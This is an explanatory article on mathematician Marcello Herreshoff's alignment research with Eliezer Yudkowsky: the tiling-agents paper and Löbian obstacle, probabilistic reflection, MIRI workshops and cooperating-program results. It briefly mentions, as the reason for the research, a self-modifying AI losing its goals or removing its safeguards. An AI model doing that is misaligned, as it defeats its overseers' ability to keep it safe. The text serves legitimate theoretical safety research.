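# Marcello Herreshoff's career in AI alignment research

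## Who is Marcello Herreshoff, and how did he come to work with Eliezer Yudkowsky?

Marcello Herreshoff is a mathematician and software engineer who did early theoretical work on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. He started in the 2000s as the apprentice of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist who co-founded the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Herreshoff holds a mathematics degree from Stanford University, worked as a software engineer at Google for five years, and became a research fellow at MIRI in 2017. When MIRI announced his appointment, it described him as one of its earliest research collaborators and listed three results he had helped produce, including a paper with Yudkowsky on AI systems that build their own successors.

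### The Singularity Institute and Friendly AI

Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute stated in its early tax filings that its purpose was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" as a technical term for a powerful AI whose goals are good for people and stay that way. In 2001 he published *Creating Friendly AI*, with a subtitle about the design of "benevolent goal architectures", according to Cato Unbound's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*. Between 2000 and 2003, he came to think that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality, so someone would have to work out how to design its goals.

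Keeping the goals good is the hard part, because an AI that improves itself rewrites its own code, including whatever holds its goals. Yudkowsky therefore wanted a theory of agents that "retain stable preferences while rewriting their source code", in the words of Edge's short profile *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky*. If each rewrite had an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the goals, the original goals would have about a 37 percent chance of surviving a million rewrites and practically no chance of surviving a billion. In his video answers to readers' questions (*Transcription of Eliezer's January 2010 video Q&A*), Yudkowsky said that a Friendly AI might have to come through a billion successive self-modifications, and argued that its designers would therefore have to work to a very precise standard.

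For this reason the institute did not plan to begin by writing programs. Yudkowsky told the same readers that he wanted an actual blueprint, but that reaching it meant first developing a precise theory that no real computer could run, and then a precise one that was practical. He saw little use in rough experimental systems, because plenty of other researchers were already building them and he thought the results mainly showed how little anyone understood. His example of the right sort of work was Judea Pearl's mathematics of probability and causation. He also wanted very few people involved, since anyone who had the full theory could use it to build a simpler and more careless AI, which he expected would destroy the world.

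Such a plan depends on finding a few unusually able people, and the institute had been looking for some time. It had launched its own programming language, Flare, in 2001 and cancelled it in 2003. In April 2003 Yudkowsky wrote to a mailing list that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers", and that he hoped to attract them with a book on rational thinking. The book presumably became the Sequences, a long series of blog essays that he finished in April 2009. In February 2005 the institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area. Over the following winter the investor Peter Thiel matched donations up to a total of $100,000, beginning a decade of support.

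The institute changed its name later, on January 30, 2013. It had just handed over the Singularity Summit, its annual public conference, to Singularity University, a separate organization. In April 2013 it announced that it would put less effort into outreach and more into the mathematics of Friendly AI. Herreshoff had been working on that mathematics, on and off, since the institute went by its original name.

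### The Rubik's Cube question

Nearly everything on record about how Marcello Herreshoff came to work with Eliezer Yudkowsky comes from Yudkowsky, who was writing about his own pupil. In the main account, the Sequences essay *Say Not “Complexity”* (on the site Read the Sequences), he uses Herreshoff to teach readers a lesson. When they met, Yudkowsky knew that Herreshoff competed at the national level in mathematical and computing olympiads, which are contests for school students. That was enough to make him take a closer look, but he did not yet know whether Herreshoff could learn to think about AI.

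Yudkowsky asked Herreshoff how an AI might discover how to solve a Rubik's Cube. Programming in a known solution is trivial, so that did not count. The AI would have to work out the laws of the cube itself and then figure out how to use them. In particular, it would need the idea of a macro (or operator), a fixed sequence of turns that moves a few pieces and leaves the others where they were. Macros make it possible to repair one part of the cube without wrecking the part already done, which matters near the end, when a single turn disturbs too much to help. Most people learn their macros from someone else, but the AI would have to invent the concept without being taught.

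During the discussion, Herreshoff said that the AI would need complexity to do one thing and complexity to do another. Yudkowsky told him not to say "complexity", and Herreshoff asked why. Yudkowsky replied that complexity should never be a goal in itself. A particular algorithm might add some, he said, but complexity for its own sake only makes things harder. Herreshoff objected that there had to be some amount of complexity that would do it. Yudkowsky asked whether he had read "A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation", an essay Yudkowsky had published in January 2005. Herreshoff said he had, and Yudkowsky told him that the word "doesn't concentrate your probability mass". Herreshoff saw the point, compared the word to "emergence", and said that now he had to think about how the thing might actually happen. Yudkowsky thought that maybe this one was teachable.

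Probability mass is the belief, adding up to 100 percent, that a person spreads over the things that might be observed. A useful explanation puts most of it on a few outcomes, and so runs a real risk of being wrong. For example, the proposal that the AI tries out short sequences of turns and stores every one that moves only three pieces implies which sequences should turn up in the AI's memory, and a programmer could check. The proposal that the AI has enough complexity is compatible with a program that solves the cube, one that never does, and anything in between. It leaves the person's belief spread evenly over all the outcomes, as it was before.

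Yudkowsky thought Herreshoff's mistake was to use the word "complexity" where he needed a mechanism. The word feels like an explanation, but the cause it names doesn't control anything, so nobody could use it to say what would happen if that cause were different. Yudkowsky thought people make this mistake by default, in an instant and below the level of words, without any special flaw of character. He had heard many people predict that the Internet would "wake up" once it became complex enough. He did not want to abolish the word, though. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data, has an exact definition, and so does Vapnik-Chervonenkis complexity, which measures how rich a variety of patterns a learning method can fit. It also makes sense to ask whether a hypothesis is too complicated for the evidence behind it.

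Yudkowsky took Herreshoff on, and they worked on AI theory together for a year. They made it a rule to say "magic" whenever they came to something they did not understand, which was often, as in "X magically does Y". Unlike "complexity" or "emergence", "magic" cannot be mistaken for an answer, so the gap stays visible until someone fills it. Yudkowsky suspected that academic life encourages the opposite habit, because researchers get more credit for a model that looks complete than for one with a marked hole. He thought founders of AI startups had an even stronger motive to hide gaps, since otherwise they would have to admit to themselves that they did not know how to build an AI. He conceded that this kind of honesty has a drawback, because the parts of a theory that contain no magic sometimes turn out to be the unimportant ones.

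In 2010 a reader of LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky had started the year before, questioned the story. The reader asked why Yudkowsky so rarely met people who could follow the correction, and why a gifted person had needed it at all. The reader considered routinely speaking of complexity as a way to attack problems strong evidence against high intelligence, even if better evidence outweighed it in Herreshoff's case. Another commenter called this the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to attribute to someone's character what their situation explains. The commenter said that clever people misjudge how rare their abilities are because they overestimate everyone else, and that the reader would stop doing so after teaching math to students who were required to learn it. The commenter also thought that an apprentice to Yudkowsky would need a certain docility, which the reader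 did not seem to have. The reader had never proposed to become his apprentice, and had already spent five years helping with math in a fourth-grade class without finding it hard to correct misunderstandings.

The reader had a point, since one good reply in one conversation is slight evidence of talent. Yudkowsky also picked the story out afterwards, when he already knew how the apprenticeship had gone. But he did not conclude much from the reply at the time. He thought only "maybe", and the olympiads had already shown Herreshoff's mathematical ability. Yudkowsky was watching for whether Herreshoff would give up a comfortable word and go back to the problem.

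### The apprenticeship

No source gives a date for this first meeting, but it must have happened between early 2005 and the spring of 2008. Herreshoff had already read the January 2005 essay when they met, and Yudkowsky looks back on a full year of their joint work in the Sequences, which were complete by April 2009. The meeting came before the institute opened its first summer intern program, which Timelines dates to 2008. The institute gave presentations at Stanford in 2005 and held the first Singularity Summit there in May 2006, but nothing connects Herreshoff to either event.

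His formal position is just as uncertain. Yudkowsky called him an "apprentice", and it is unclear whether Herreshoff also had a job title or a salary. The institute described him as a "research collaborator" in 2017, years later. The institute's earliest page to mention him appears to be the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter*, which lists him as one of four participants in a week of Friendly AI mathematics in Berkeley that November.

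Herreshoff earned a B.S. in mathematics with honors at Stanford and twice received an honorable mention in the Putnam Competition, the leading mathematics contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. MIRI gives no years for the degree or the contests, so they may have come before, during or after the apprenticeship. Yudkowsky, by contrast, never attended college, according to the introduction to Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. He said in the video answers that he would have to take time off to study mathematics he expected to need.

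After they had known each other for some time, Yudkowsky asked Herreshoff whether he could think of anyone who seemed substantially more naturally intelligent than Yudkowsky himself. Herreshoff felt free to give an unwelcome answer and named the mathematician John Conway, whom he had met at a summer math camp. Yudkowsky recounted this on his blog, with some chagrin, and Herreshoff replied in the comments. He maintained that Conway was far ahead in mathematics and that Yudkowsky was unlikely to catch up, but he rated Yudkowsky well above Conway in philosophical intuition. He also wrote that the blog posts were making explicit the "helpful little nudges" he remembered from their work together. The comment is a rare first-hand account by Herreshoff of those years, and it fits the Rubik's Cube story, in which Yudkowsky taught through small corrections.

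Yudkowsky described how they worked in his video answers, which the post *Less Wrong Q&A with Eliezer Yudkowsky* says he filmed on December 11, 2009. The two sat with notebooks and traded ideas, sometimes falling silent to think. One made a proposal and the other pointed out its flaws. When a line of thought ran out, they stared at each other until they found a new one. They worked for two or three hours, stopped for lunch, worked another two or three hours, and took the whole next day off, because Yudkowsky could not work productively on the problem two days in a row. Herreshoff needed less time to recover. Yudkowsky suspected this was partly because Herreshoff was inexperienced and not yet facing the most difficult parts of the problem as directly.

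A reader had asked what would happen to the research if Yudkowsky disappeared. Yudkowsky replied that Herreshoff was the main person he had worked with on it. At the end of 2009, he did not think Herreshoff could replace him yet, but said he was young and might one day take over the lead. Michael Vassar, then the institute's president, would take responsibility for the whole project, and Herreshoff would have the job of recognizing another Yudkowsky if one showed up.

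In the January 2010 transcription, Yudkowsky also described a second period of joint work with Herreshoff, a "decent season" of it in 2009, after he stopped blogging regularly over the summer. They had suspected that something, which Yudkowsky did not identify to his readers, was going to be a problem. They did not solve it, but they stated precisely and formally what they wanted an AI to do and why the obvious way of doing it fails. They also found one workaround, which lacked some of the properties a real solution should have. Yudkowsky said that most of the real progress from such sessions consisted of things he would rather not talk about, the main exception being Timeless Decision Theory, an account of rational choice that he had posted on LessWrong.

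## What did he and Yudkowsky find about AI systems that build their own successors?

Yudkowsky did not say in 2010 which problem he and Herreshoff had been stuck on, but it was probably the one in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. He announced an early draft of the paper on LessWrong in June 2013, and a later revision is dated October 2013. The paper fits his description well, since it states exactly what a self-modifying AI should be able to do, explains why the obvious design cannot do it, and offers workarounds that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered incomplete. They write in the first footnote that they did the initial research and that MIRI workshops in November 2012 and April 2013 then refined it, but they do not say which of them did what.

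Their main finding is that an AI built in the most straightforward way to act only on mathematical proof cannot approve a successor that reasons as powerfully as it does. Each generation can approve only a weaker successor, and after enough generations, the latest AI can approve none.

### What the agent has to prove

The paper treats self-modification as a special case of building another agent, because an AI that rewrites its code in effect builds a successor on the same hardware and hands control to it. Most rewrites would change little, so each agent would usually closely resemble the one that built it. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Tiling agents theory*, compares such agents to "repeating tiles on a tesselated plane".

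The agent in the paper has a goal and a formal system, which is a fixed set of axioms and rules for proving things. It takes an action only if it finds a proof in that system that the action will achieve the goal. Few people expect a real AI to work like this. Abram Demski, who later took up the problem, explains in his November 2024 post *Seeking Collaborators* that researchers began with logic because it already had good tools for studying systems that reason about themselves, and probability theory did not.

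In the paper's example, the goal is for two registers, slots in a computer's memory, to hold numbers with a sum of 8 and a product of 12. An agent that fills in the registers itself can simply prove that 2 plus 6 is 8 and 2 times 6 is 12, conclude that writing 2 and 6 will achieve the goal, and write them.

Suppose the AI instead builds a successor to fill in the registers. If the parent works out in advance that the successor will write 2 and 6, it can use the same proof, but then it has already done the successor's work. The reason to build a better reasoner is to get answers the parent could not have found. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore require any solution to respect what they call the Vingean principle, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who held that authors cannot work out what characters much smarter than themselves would do. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) explain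 in *Understanding Trust* that the parent may be unable to predict the successor's actions, so it has to come to trust the successor through more abstract reasoning about what the successor is like.

The parent knows that the successor will write a pair of numbers only if it has proved that they add up to 8 and multiply to 12. To conclude that the registers will end up right, the parent also needs the premise that whatever the successor proves is true.

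Even if a successor acts only when it has a proof of safety, its actions are safe only if those proofs are right. If the successor uses the parent's own formal system, the parent has to prove that this system proves only truths. This is a separate premise, and it is easy to miss. In the comments on *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, a less technical introduction from December 2013, a reader suggested that the parent need only require its successor not to act without a proof of safety, and not to build anything that lacks the same restriction. The reader worried only that such agents could never improve their logic.

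### Löb's theorem

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that this is impossible. His theorem is about statements of the form "if this claim is provable, then it is true". A formal system strong enough for arithmetic can prove such a statement about its own proofs only if it can already prove the claim itself. A system that proved all such statements would therefore prove every claim, including that 0 equals 1.

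The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Take any claim C, and suppose the system proves "if C is provable, then C". Logicians can construct a sentence L that amounts to "if L is provable, then C". The system can now reason as follows. Suppose L is provable. Then the system can also prove that L is provable, and by combining the two it can prove C. So C is provable, and by the starting assumption C is true. This shows that if L is provable, then C, which is what L amounts to, so the system has proved L. L is therefore provable, and so C is true.

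The trouble appears in the register example. The parent has to rule out, for instance, that its successor will find a proof that 3 times 5 is 12, and write 3 and 5. The system also proves that 3 times 5 is not 12, so it would be inconsistent if it proved both. To rule this out, the parent would have to prove that its own system is consistent, and Kurt Gödel had shown in 1931 that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. A designer could get around the problem here by making the successor multiply the numbers before it writes them, but a check like this isn't possible for an action whose results lie years in the future.

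Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. An agent can still trust a system weaker than its own. If ordinary arithmetic is level 0, then level 1 is level 0 plus an axiom that whatever level 0 proves is true, level 2 adds the same axiom about level 1, and level 3 adds it about level 2. An agent that reasons at level 3 can approve a successor at level 2, which can approve one at level 1, which can approve one at level 0. This third successor can still fill in registers, but it cannot approve any successor that reasons by proof, not even an exact copy of itself. Strictly speaking, it cannot even approve leaving itself running, since its future self would be such a copy.

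Each generation therefore uses up one level of trust. Yudkowsky had said that a Friendly AI might go through a billion self-modifications. Such an AI would have to start at level one billion and would end up with the weakest logic, even though nothing had made its earlier logic look less reliable. Starting at a higher level would only delay this. Logicians can extend the levels to infinite ordinal numbers, but any descending sequence of these still ends after finitely many steps.

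### Ways around the obstacle

One way around the obstacle is an endless series of systems, each of which proves that the next is consistent. Benja Fallenstein, who became a researcher at MIRI, showed in a 2013 note that such a series exists. In one such construction, system n has the axioms of arithmetic plus the axiom that if no number up to n encodes a proof of a contradiction in set theory, then system n + 1 is consistent. For any particular n, a computer can check that none of those numbers encodes such a proof, so each system proves that the next is consistent.

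This does not lead to a contradiction, provided set theory is consistent, even though it looks as if it should. If set theory did contain a contradiction, the extra axioms would have no effect from the number encoding its proof onward, so the chain of trust would be finite and every system in it would be consistent. Set theory can prove this. So if one of the systems were inconsistent, set theory could prove its own consistency, which Gödel showed is impossible unless set theory is already inconsistent.

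But consistency supports only some kinds of goals. If a consistent system proves that a program will never print an error, the program never will, because if it did, the system could confirm the error by following the program step by step and would contradict itself. A proof that something will eventually happen lacks this guarantee, because no amount of waiting could show that it is wrong. To trust those proofs as well, an agent must believe that its successor's system is sound, meaning that everything the system proves is true.

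In another 2013 note, *The Procrastination Paradox*, Yudkowsky showed what goes wrong. An agent has to make sure that a button eventually gets pressed, with no deadline. At each step it can press the button or leave the job to its successor. It knows that the successor will act only on a proof that the button will get pressed, and it trusts the successor's proofs, so it concludes that it can safely leave the button alone. Every successor reasons the same way, so the button never gets pressed.

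Yudkowsky used the story to illustrate a theorem that he credits to Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. They showed that if every system in an infinite sequence includes arithmetic and proves that the next system is sound, the systems can have only nonstandard models. This means that their axioms can be true only of a number line with extra "numbers" that are larger than all the ordinary ones. On such a number line, someone does press the button, but at a time that comes after every ordinary moment. The theorem limits what an endless series of such systems can achieve, since the systems may be free of contradictions and still be wrong about the ordinary numbers of steps that an AI actually runs for.

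Another device in the paper, parametric polymorphism, uses the same system in every generation. The system includes a symbol, kappa, for an unspecified whole number. The agent may trust a proof about kappa, but only as a claim about kappa minus one. If the goal is to keep a machine safe for kappa steps, for example, the parent checks the next step itself and relies on its successor's proof for the remaining kappa minus one. The successor can do the same, and because kappa could be any whole number, the pattern can continue indefinitely. But the agent still does not fully trust its own kind of reasoning. If its successor proves a fact unrelated to kappa, the parent can conclude only that the fact is true if kappa is at least one.

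Herreshoff and Yudkowsky acknowledged in their abstract that these technical methods avoid the obstacle but only partly address the underlying puzzles about how a rational agent should think. They also extended their formalism to environments that the agent knows only in part and, very crudely, to probabilities. They left open which rule a self-modifying agent should use to make decisions when it has only probabilities.

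### Does it matter for real AI?

People predict their own behavior by induction from experience, and Löb's theorem does not prevent this. Critics of MIRI's work asked why the theorem should be a problem for an AI. They argued that evolution had produced reasoners without this problem, so ordinary AI development might too, without help from logicians. One critic, a formal verification researcher, added that programmers routinely prove facts about complicated software. No method can do this for every possible program, but an AI could choose successors that are easy to analyze and accept only changes that come with a proof of safety.

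Yudkowsky and Herreshoff begin by requiring an AI to prove that each change it makes to itself is safe. This becomes a problem when the new program will also choose its actions by looking for proofs, because proving that program safe requires the premise that Löb's theorem rules out. The AI could avoid the problem by building only simpler successors, but then it would give up the ability it was trying to pass on.

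The comparison with people is harder to answer, and Herreshoff and Yudkowsky did not really dispute it. In their fifth footnote, they presented the obstacle as a crisp first problem to work on and said they were not claiming it would stop anyone from building an AI. They hoped that solving a precise problem would lead to a better general theory of agents that reason about themselves.

A defender of the research asked the verification researcher to imagine being a computer emulation of a human brain, trying to become superintelligent by making billions of small changes to itself while keeping the same values. The defender expected that ordinary careful judgment would not be reliable enough, so the emulation would either lose its values or stop long before it became superintelligent. This is a good argument for requiring very high confidence, but a weaker one for requiring proof, because an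 agent may have other ways to become that confident.

Another defender pointed out that nobody had a formal account of how an agent could conclude that its decisions are good because its beliefs match reality. Probability weakens the impossibility results, but it had not produced a positive result. The defender thought people might well build a powerful AI without such an account and then have a poor idea of how it would behave. That is a reason to want the theory, though the critics were right that nobody had given a realistic example of an AI that would fail without it.

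### From proof to probability

MIRI kept working on the problem under the name "Vingean reflection", one of the research areas in *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014). To move from proof to probability, researchers first needed agents that could have beliefs about themselves. Jessica Taylor, Paul Christiano and Fallenstein used reflective oracles to describe such agents. But an agent with a reflective oracle can foresee the output of any computation, including its own, so it does not have to trust a successor that it can't predict. MIRI's later theory of logical induction, which describes how a reasoner with limited computing power can assign probabilities to mathematical claims, does not assume such foresight. According to *Seeking Collaborators*, logical induction has led to one limited tiling result.

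By November 2024, Demski knew of nobody else from the earlier work who was still studying tiling. He was looking for collaborators on an unfunded, part-time project from January to April 2025. He still considered tiling perhaps the best-motivated approach to theoretical AI safety, since an AI that would remove its safeguards if it got the chance is in effect an opponent. He also thought the results were a long way from yielding useful advice for anyone building AI.

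A commenter asked how much the Löbian obstacle mattered, and suggested studying AI systems whose basic learning algorithm stays fixed, as it does in current deep learning. The question was addressed to the post's author, Demski, so the reply was almost certainly his. He wrote that he had "lost interest in the Löbian approach to tiling". He thought probabilistic results could be strong enough with fewer suspicious-looking tricks, and he preferred proving that a system as a whole is safe to making it prove that each action is safe. A later reply, apparently also his, was that a fixed learning algorithm is not much comfort if nobody understands what it produces, because agents with their own opinions about self-improvement might arise inside it.

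Demski and colleagues published the first results of this approach in March 2025, as mathematical sketches. The sketches build on Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Their agent maximizes expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by probability. It does not need to be certain that all its successor's conclusions are true. They define the agent as trusting its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self when it has the chance.

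The agent follows updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009 in response to Yudkowsky's Timeless Decision Theory. It does what it would have wanted to commit to before learning its situation. For example, suppose a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying just loses the agent $10, and the standard decision theories recommend refusing. But before the flip, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average. An updateless agent pays, so it doesn't need to rewrite itself in advance to make sure it will.

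If the agent chooses its responses to all possible situations in a single calculation, the proof of tiling takes only a few lines. Any plan that involves self-modification leads to the same outward behavior as some plan that does not, so self-modification cannot be strictly better if the environment rewards only outward behavior. But Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because the agent has settled everything in advance and has no later decisions to trust. A realistic agent has to do some new thinking when it reaches a new situation.

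They therefore also study an agent that chooses one response at a time, which can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks it twice to press a red or a green button, wiping its memory of the first choice in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing for a mixture. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, it will press red now and miss the better outcome. They have to assume that situations like this do not come up.

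Given that assumption, their best proof compares forcing a particular later response with leaving the later self alone. Forcing a response is worth the same as giving that response without any modification. The agent knows that its later self will pick the response with the highest expected utility, and it expects this to turn out at least as well as any response it could force. So it has nothing to gain from self-modification, and it can conclude this without knowing which response its later self will pick. This reasoning satisfies the principle Yudkowsky and Herreshoff laid down in 2013 and does not use Löb's theorem.

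However, the proof requires that the agent not underestimate how valuable its later choice will be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. Each self-modification can also change only one response and cannot trigger further modifications, unlike those of an AI that repeatedly rewrites its own code. Finally, the agent needs probabilities about its own probabilities. Demski and colleagues suggest a framework for these from another 2013 paper that Herreshoff co-wrote, but it would take more computation than any real machine could do.

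*Tiling Without Omniscience*, a follow-up that was online by June 2026, relaxes the requirement that the agent know the value of its later choice. If the agent's estimate may be off by up to some small amount, modifying itself can appear better than staying unchanged by at most that amount, because the rest of the proof does not magnify the error. This still doesn't guarantee tiling, which would require the error to shrink toward zero as the agent learns, for every later choice that a self-modification could affect.

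## What came out of the MIRI workshops he attended from 2012 to 2014?

Herreshoff attended four of the seven workshops on "Logic, Probability, and Reflection" that MIRI held between November 2012 and May 2014, according to *Research Workshops*, MIRI's list of meetings and participants. Two papers he co-wrote began there. One is about how a reasoner can have consistent beliefs about its own probabilities, which gets around a famous limit on what a language can express about truth. The other is about programs that read each other's code and cooperate because each can prove that the other will.

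### The four workshops

The institute held the first workshop in Berkeley from November 11 to 18, 2012, before it changed its name. The four participants were Yudkowsky, Herreshoff, Paul Christiano of UC Berkeley, and Mihály Bárász, who worked at Google, as Herreshoff did by then. They were looking for a way around the Löbian obstacle and arrived at the result about probability.

The next workshop ran from April 3 to 24, 2013, and added eight people, including Fallenstein, Armstrong, Andrew Critch and Patrick LaVictoire, then at the University of Wisconsin. MIRI planned for all twelve to attend until April 11 and for the original four to continue alone for another thirteen days. The participants improved the November result, did the work behind the paper on cooperating programs, and refined parametric polymorphism, Fallenstein's way around the Löbian obstacle.

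Eight people, including Demski, met from July 8 to 14, 2013. They worked on the Löbian obstacle and on Demski's ideas for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that no one has yet proved or refuted. Their main result was negative. A single counterexample would refute the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, so a reasoner can treat that claim like a scientific law and grow more confident with each even number that passes the test. But no single number could refute the claim that infinitely many primes come in pairs two apart. The participants proved that a reasoner who learns this way, and approaches certainty about every true law-like claim, may give some true claims of this second kind a probability that shrinks to zero.

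Herreshoff is not on MIRI's lists for the next three workshops. He returned for the one from May 3 to 11, 2014, where nine returning participants worked on various problems in Friendly AI. Christiano, Bárász and LaVictoire were there again, and so was Nate Soares, then also at Google. The workshop led to at least one technical report.

### Probability in place of truth

In March 2013, MIRI released a draft by Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász, later titled *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. In *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), MIRI called the result a "loophole" in a theorem the logician Alfred Tarski published in 1936.

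Tarski proved that a consistent language able to describe its own sentences cannot contain a word that means "true" for all of them. If it did, someone could write "this sentence is not true", which would be true exactly when it was false. The theorem matters for self-modifying agents because trusting a successor's proofs means believing a general claim about truth.

Logicians usually respond by discussing the truth of a language's sentences only in a stronger language, or by leaving some sentences undefined, neither true nor false. The first approach recreates the descending levels of the Löbian obstacle. Christiano and his co-authors objected to the second because nothing limits how many sentences are undefined, and many of these matter to a system reasoning about itself. They proposed giving every sentence a probability and including a symbol P in the language for those probabilities.

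The probabilities have to be coherent. This means that someone could have produced them by giving a weight to every possible world in which the axioms hold, and then adding up the weights of the worlds in which a sentence is true. Contradictions therefore get probability 0, and whatever the axioms imply gets probability 1. The probabilities also have to be roughly right about themselves, which the authors express as a reflection rule. For any sentence φ and any fractions a and b:

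If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P("φ") < b) = 1.

For example, a reasoner who gives rain a probability of 0.7 must be certain that this probability lies between 0.69 and 0.71.

In a LessWrong post, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky used the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%" to explain how the rule handles paradoxes. If a reasoner assigns the sentence 40 percent, the rule makes the reasoner certain that this probability lies between 35 and 45 percent. The reasoner is then certain that the sentence is false, and should have assigned it 0. If the reasoner assigns 20 percent, the sentence is certainly true by the same argument, and the reasoner should have assigned it 100 percent.

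That leaves exactly 30 percent. The rule then makes the reasoner certain that the probability lies between 29.99 and 30.01 percent, or in any narrower range around 30, but it does not determine which side of 30 the probability is on. The reasoner can think there is a 30 percent chance that the probability is slightly below 30 percent. The sentence is true only in that case, so it gets 30 percent, as required.

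The rule works in only one direction. The converse, that a reasoner who is certain that a probability lies in some range is always right, fails for the sentence "you assign this a probability below 1". If its probability were below 1, the reasoner would be certain of that, and so certain of the sentence, which would make the probability 1. So the probability must be 1, and the reasoner is then certain that it is below 1, which is false. The rule alone allows this error, which is smaller than any fraction. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* quotes a closing passage from the paper, which concludes that Tarski's result arises, in a sense, only because complete certainty leaves no room for even so small an error. One of the paper's authors compared this error to the way programmers avoid testing whether two decimal numbers in a computer are exactly equal.

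The four used a theorem by the mathematician Shizuo Kakutani to show that some P obeys the rule for every sentence at once. For any coherent P, they considered the list of every correct statement of the form "P(φ) lies strictly between a and b", and the collection of all coherent probability functions that assign probability 1 to every statement on that list. These functions have accurate beliefs about P, but most of them differ from P. They needed a P that belongs to its own collection, because that P has accurate beliefs about itself.

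Kakutani's theorem guarantees that one exists if the functions and collections meet certain conditions. One condition is that any mixture of two functions in a collection also belongs to it. Another is that if a sequence of functions approaches P, and members chosen from each function's collection approach some function Q, then Q belongs to P's collection. This condition holds because the rule uses strict inequalities. If P(φ) lies strictly between 0.29 and 0.31, every function close enough to P also gives φ a probability in that range. The members chosen for those functions therefore assign probability 1 to the statement that φ's probability is in that range, and so does Q. A rule about exact values would fail, since functions very close to P might all give φ a slightly different probability.

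The theorem guarantees that such a P exists but gives no method for finding it, and no program could compute one. Anyone with such a program could go through all sentences in order, each time accepting either the sentence or its negation, as long as the choice had positive probability together with the earlier ones. This would produce a computable list of answers to every question in arithmetic, none of them contradicting the axioms, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules that out.

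### What the probability result left open

According to Yudkowsky, Christiano came to the November workshop with the idea of using a fixed-point theorem to get consistent beliefs about probabilities. The four then spent the week proving that version after version either could not work or would not help with self-modifying AI. A day after the workshop was supposed to end, they found one that looked as if it might work. Yudkowsky thought they would have stopped at another batch of impossibility results if they had not expected the problem to be solvable.

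He also wrote that they had not yet overcome the Löbian obstacle, because they still needed a version that a computer could use and an example of an agent using it to modify itself. Another difficulty is that if P obeys the reflection rule, it cannot assign probability 1 to the statement that it obeys the rule for all sentences, because that leads to a contradiction. This closely resembles the original problem with proofs.

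Readers on LessWrong checked the draft closely. One noticed that the main theorem as printed was trivial, because it covered only sentences that do not mention P. The proof did cover the others, so only the wording needed correcting. The same reader was dissatisfied that nobody had shown how to define P in the original language. Tarski's theorem still makes this impossible for some kinds of probability. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) considers functions that assign probability 1 to every arithmetic sentence that is true of the ordinary whole numbers. A definition of such a function within arithmetic would also define truth. The P of Christiano and his co-authors avoids this because it must assign probability 1 only to what the axioms imply.

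Gary Drescher, whose book *Good and Real* helped inspire the paper on cooperating programs, raised a problem about decisions. His example uses a sentence G, "you assign this a probability below 10 percent", which by the earlier reasoning gets a probability of exactly 10 percent. An agent can choose action A, which pays $10 if G is false and nothing if G is true, or action B, which pays $5. Since A is worth $9 on average, the agent should choose it. But Drescher described a P that appears to meet all the conditions and assigns probability 1 to the agent choosing B. The agent values each action using probabilities conditional on taking it. Because A has probability 0, the reflection rule hardly restricts the probability of G given A, and P can set it above 50 percent. A then seems to be worth less than $5, so the agent chooses B, in agreement with P. Drescher concluded that the agent would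 need some further criterion for choosing among the possible Ps.

Another commenter had run into a similar problem and agreed that the rule was too weak. Strengthening it to require accurate beliefs about P even in the imagined case where the agent chooses A doesn't work, because the agent would then know that P favors B and would not choose A. The commenter thought that applying the theory to updateless decision theory would require new insights.

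### Programs that prove they will cooperate

The other paper is about the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $3 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays a dollar more whatever the other player does, so game theorists have generally concluded that rational players who play only once will both defect.

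The result can change if the players are programs that read each other's source code first. A program can cooperate with exact copies of itself and defect against everything else. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called a pair of such programs a program equilibrium, because neither player could gain by submitting a different program. But adding a single comment to one program's code would make the other defect. J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee had each proposed this program in the 1980s, one in BASIC and the other as a mathematical formula. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues point out in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (2014) that these two versions would have defected against each other.

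That is the shorter version of the paper, written for a workshop at the AI conference AAAI-14. The full version, *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), studies a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it finds a proof in ordinary arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as arithmetic proves only truths, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

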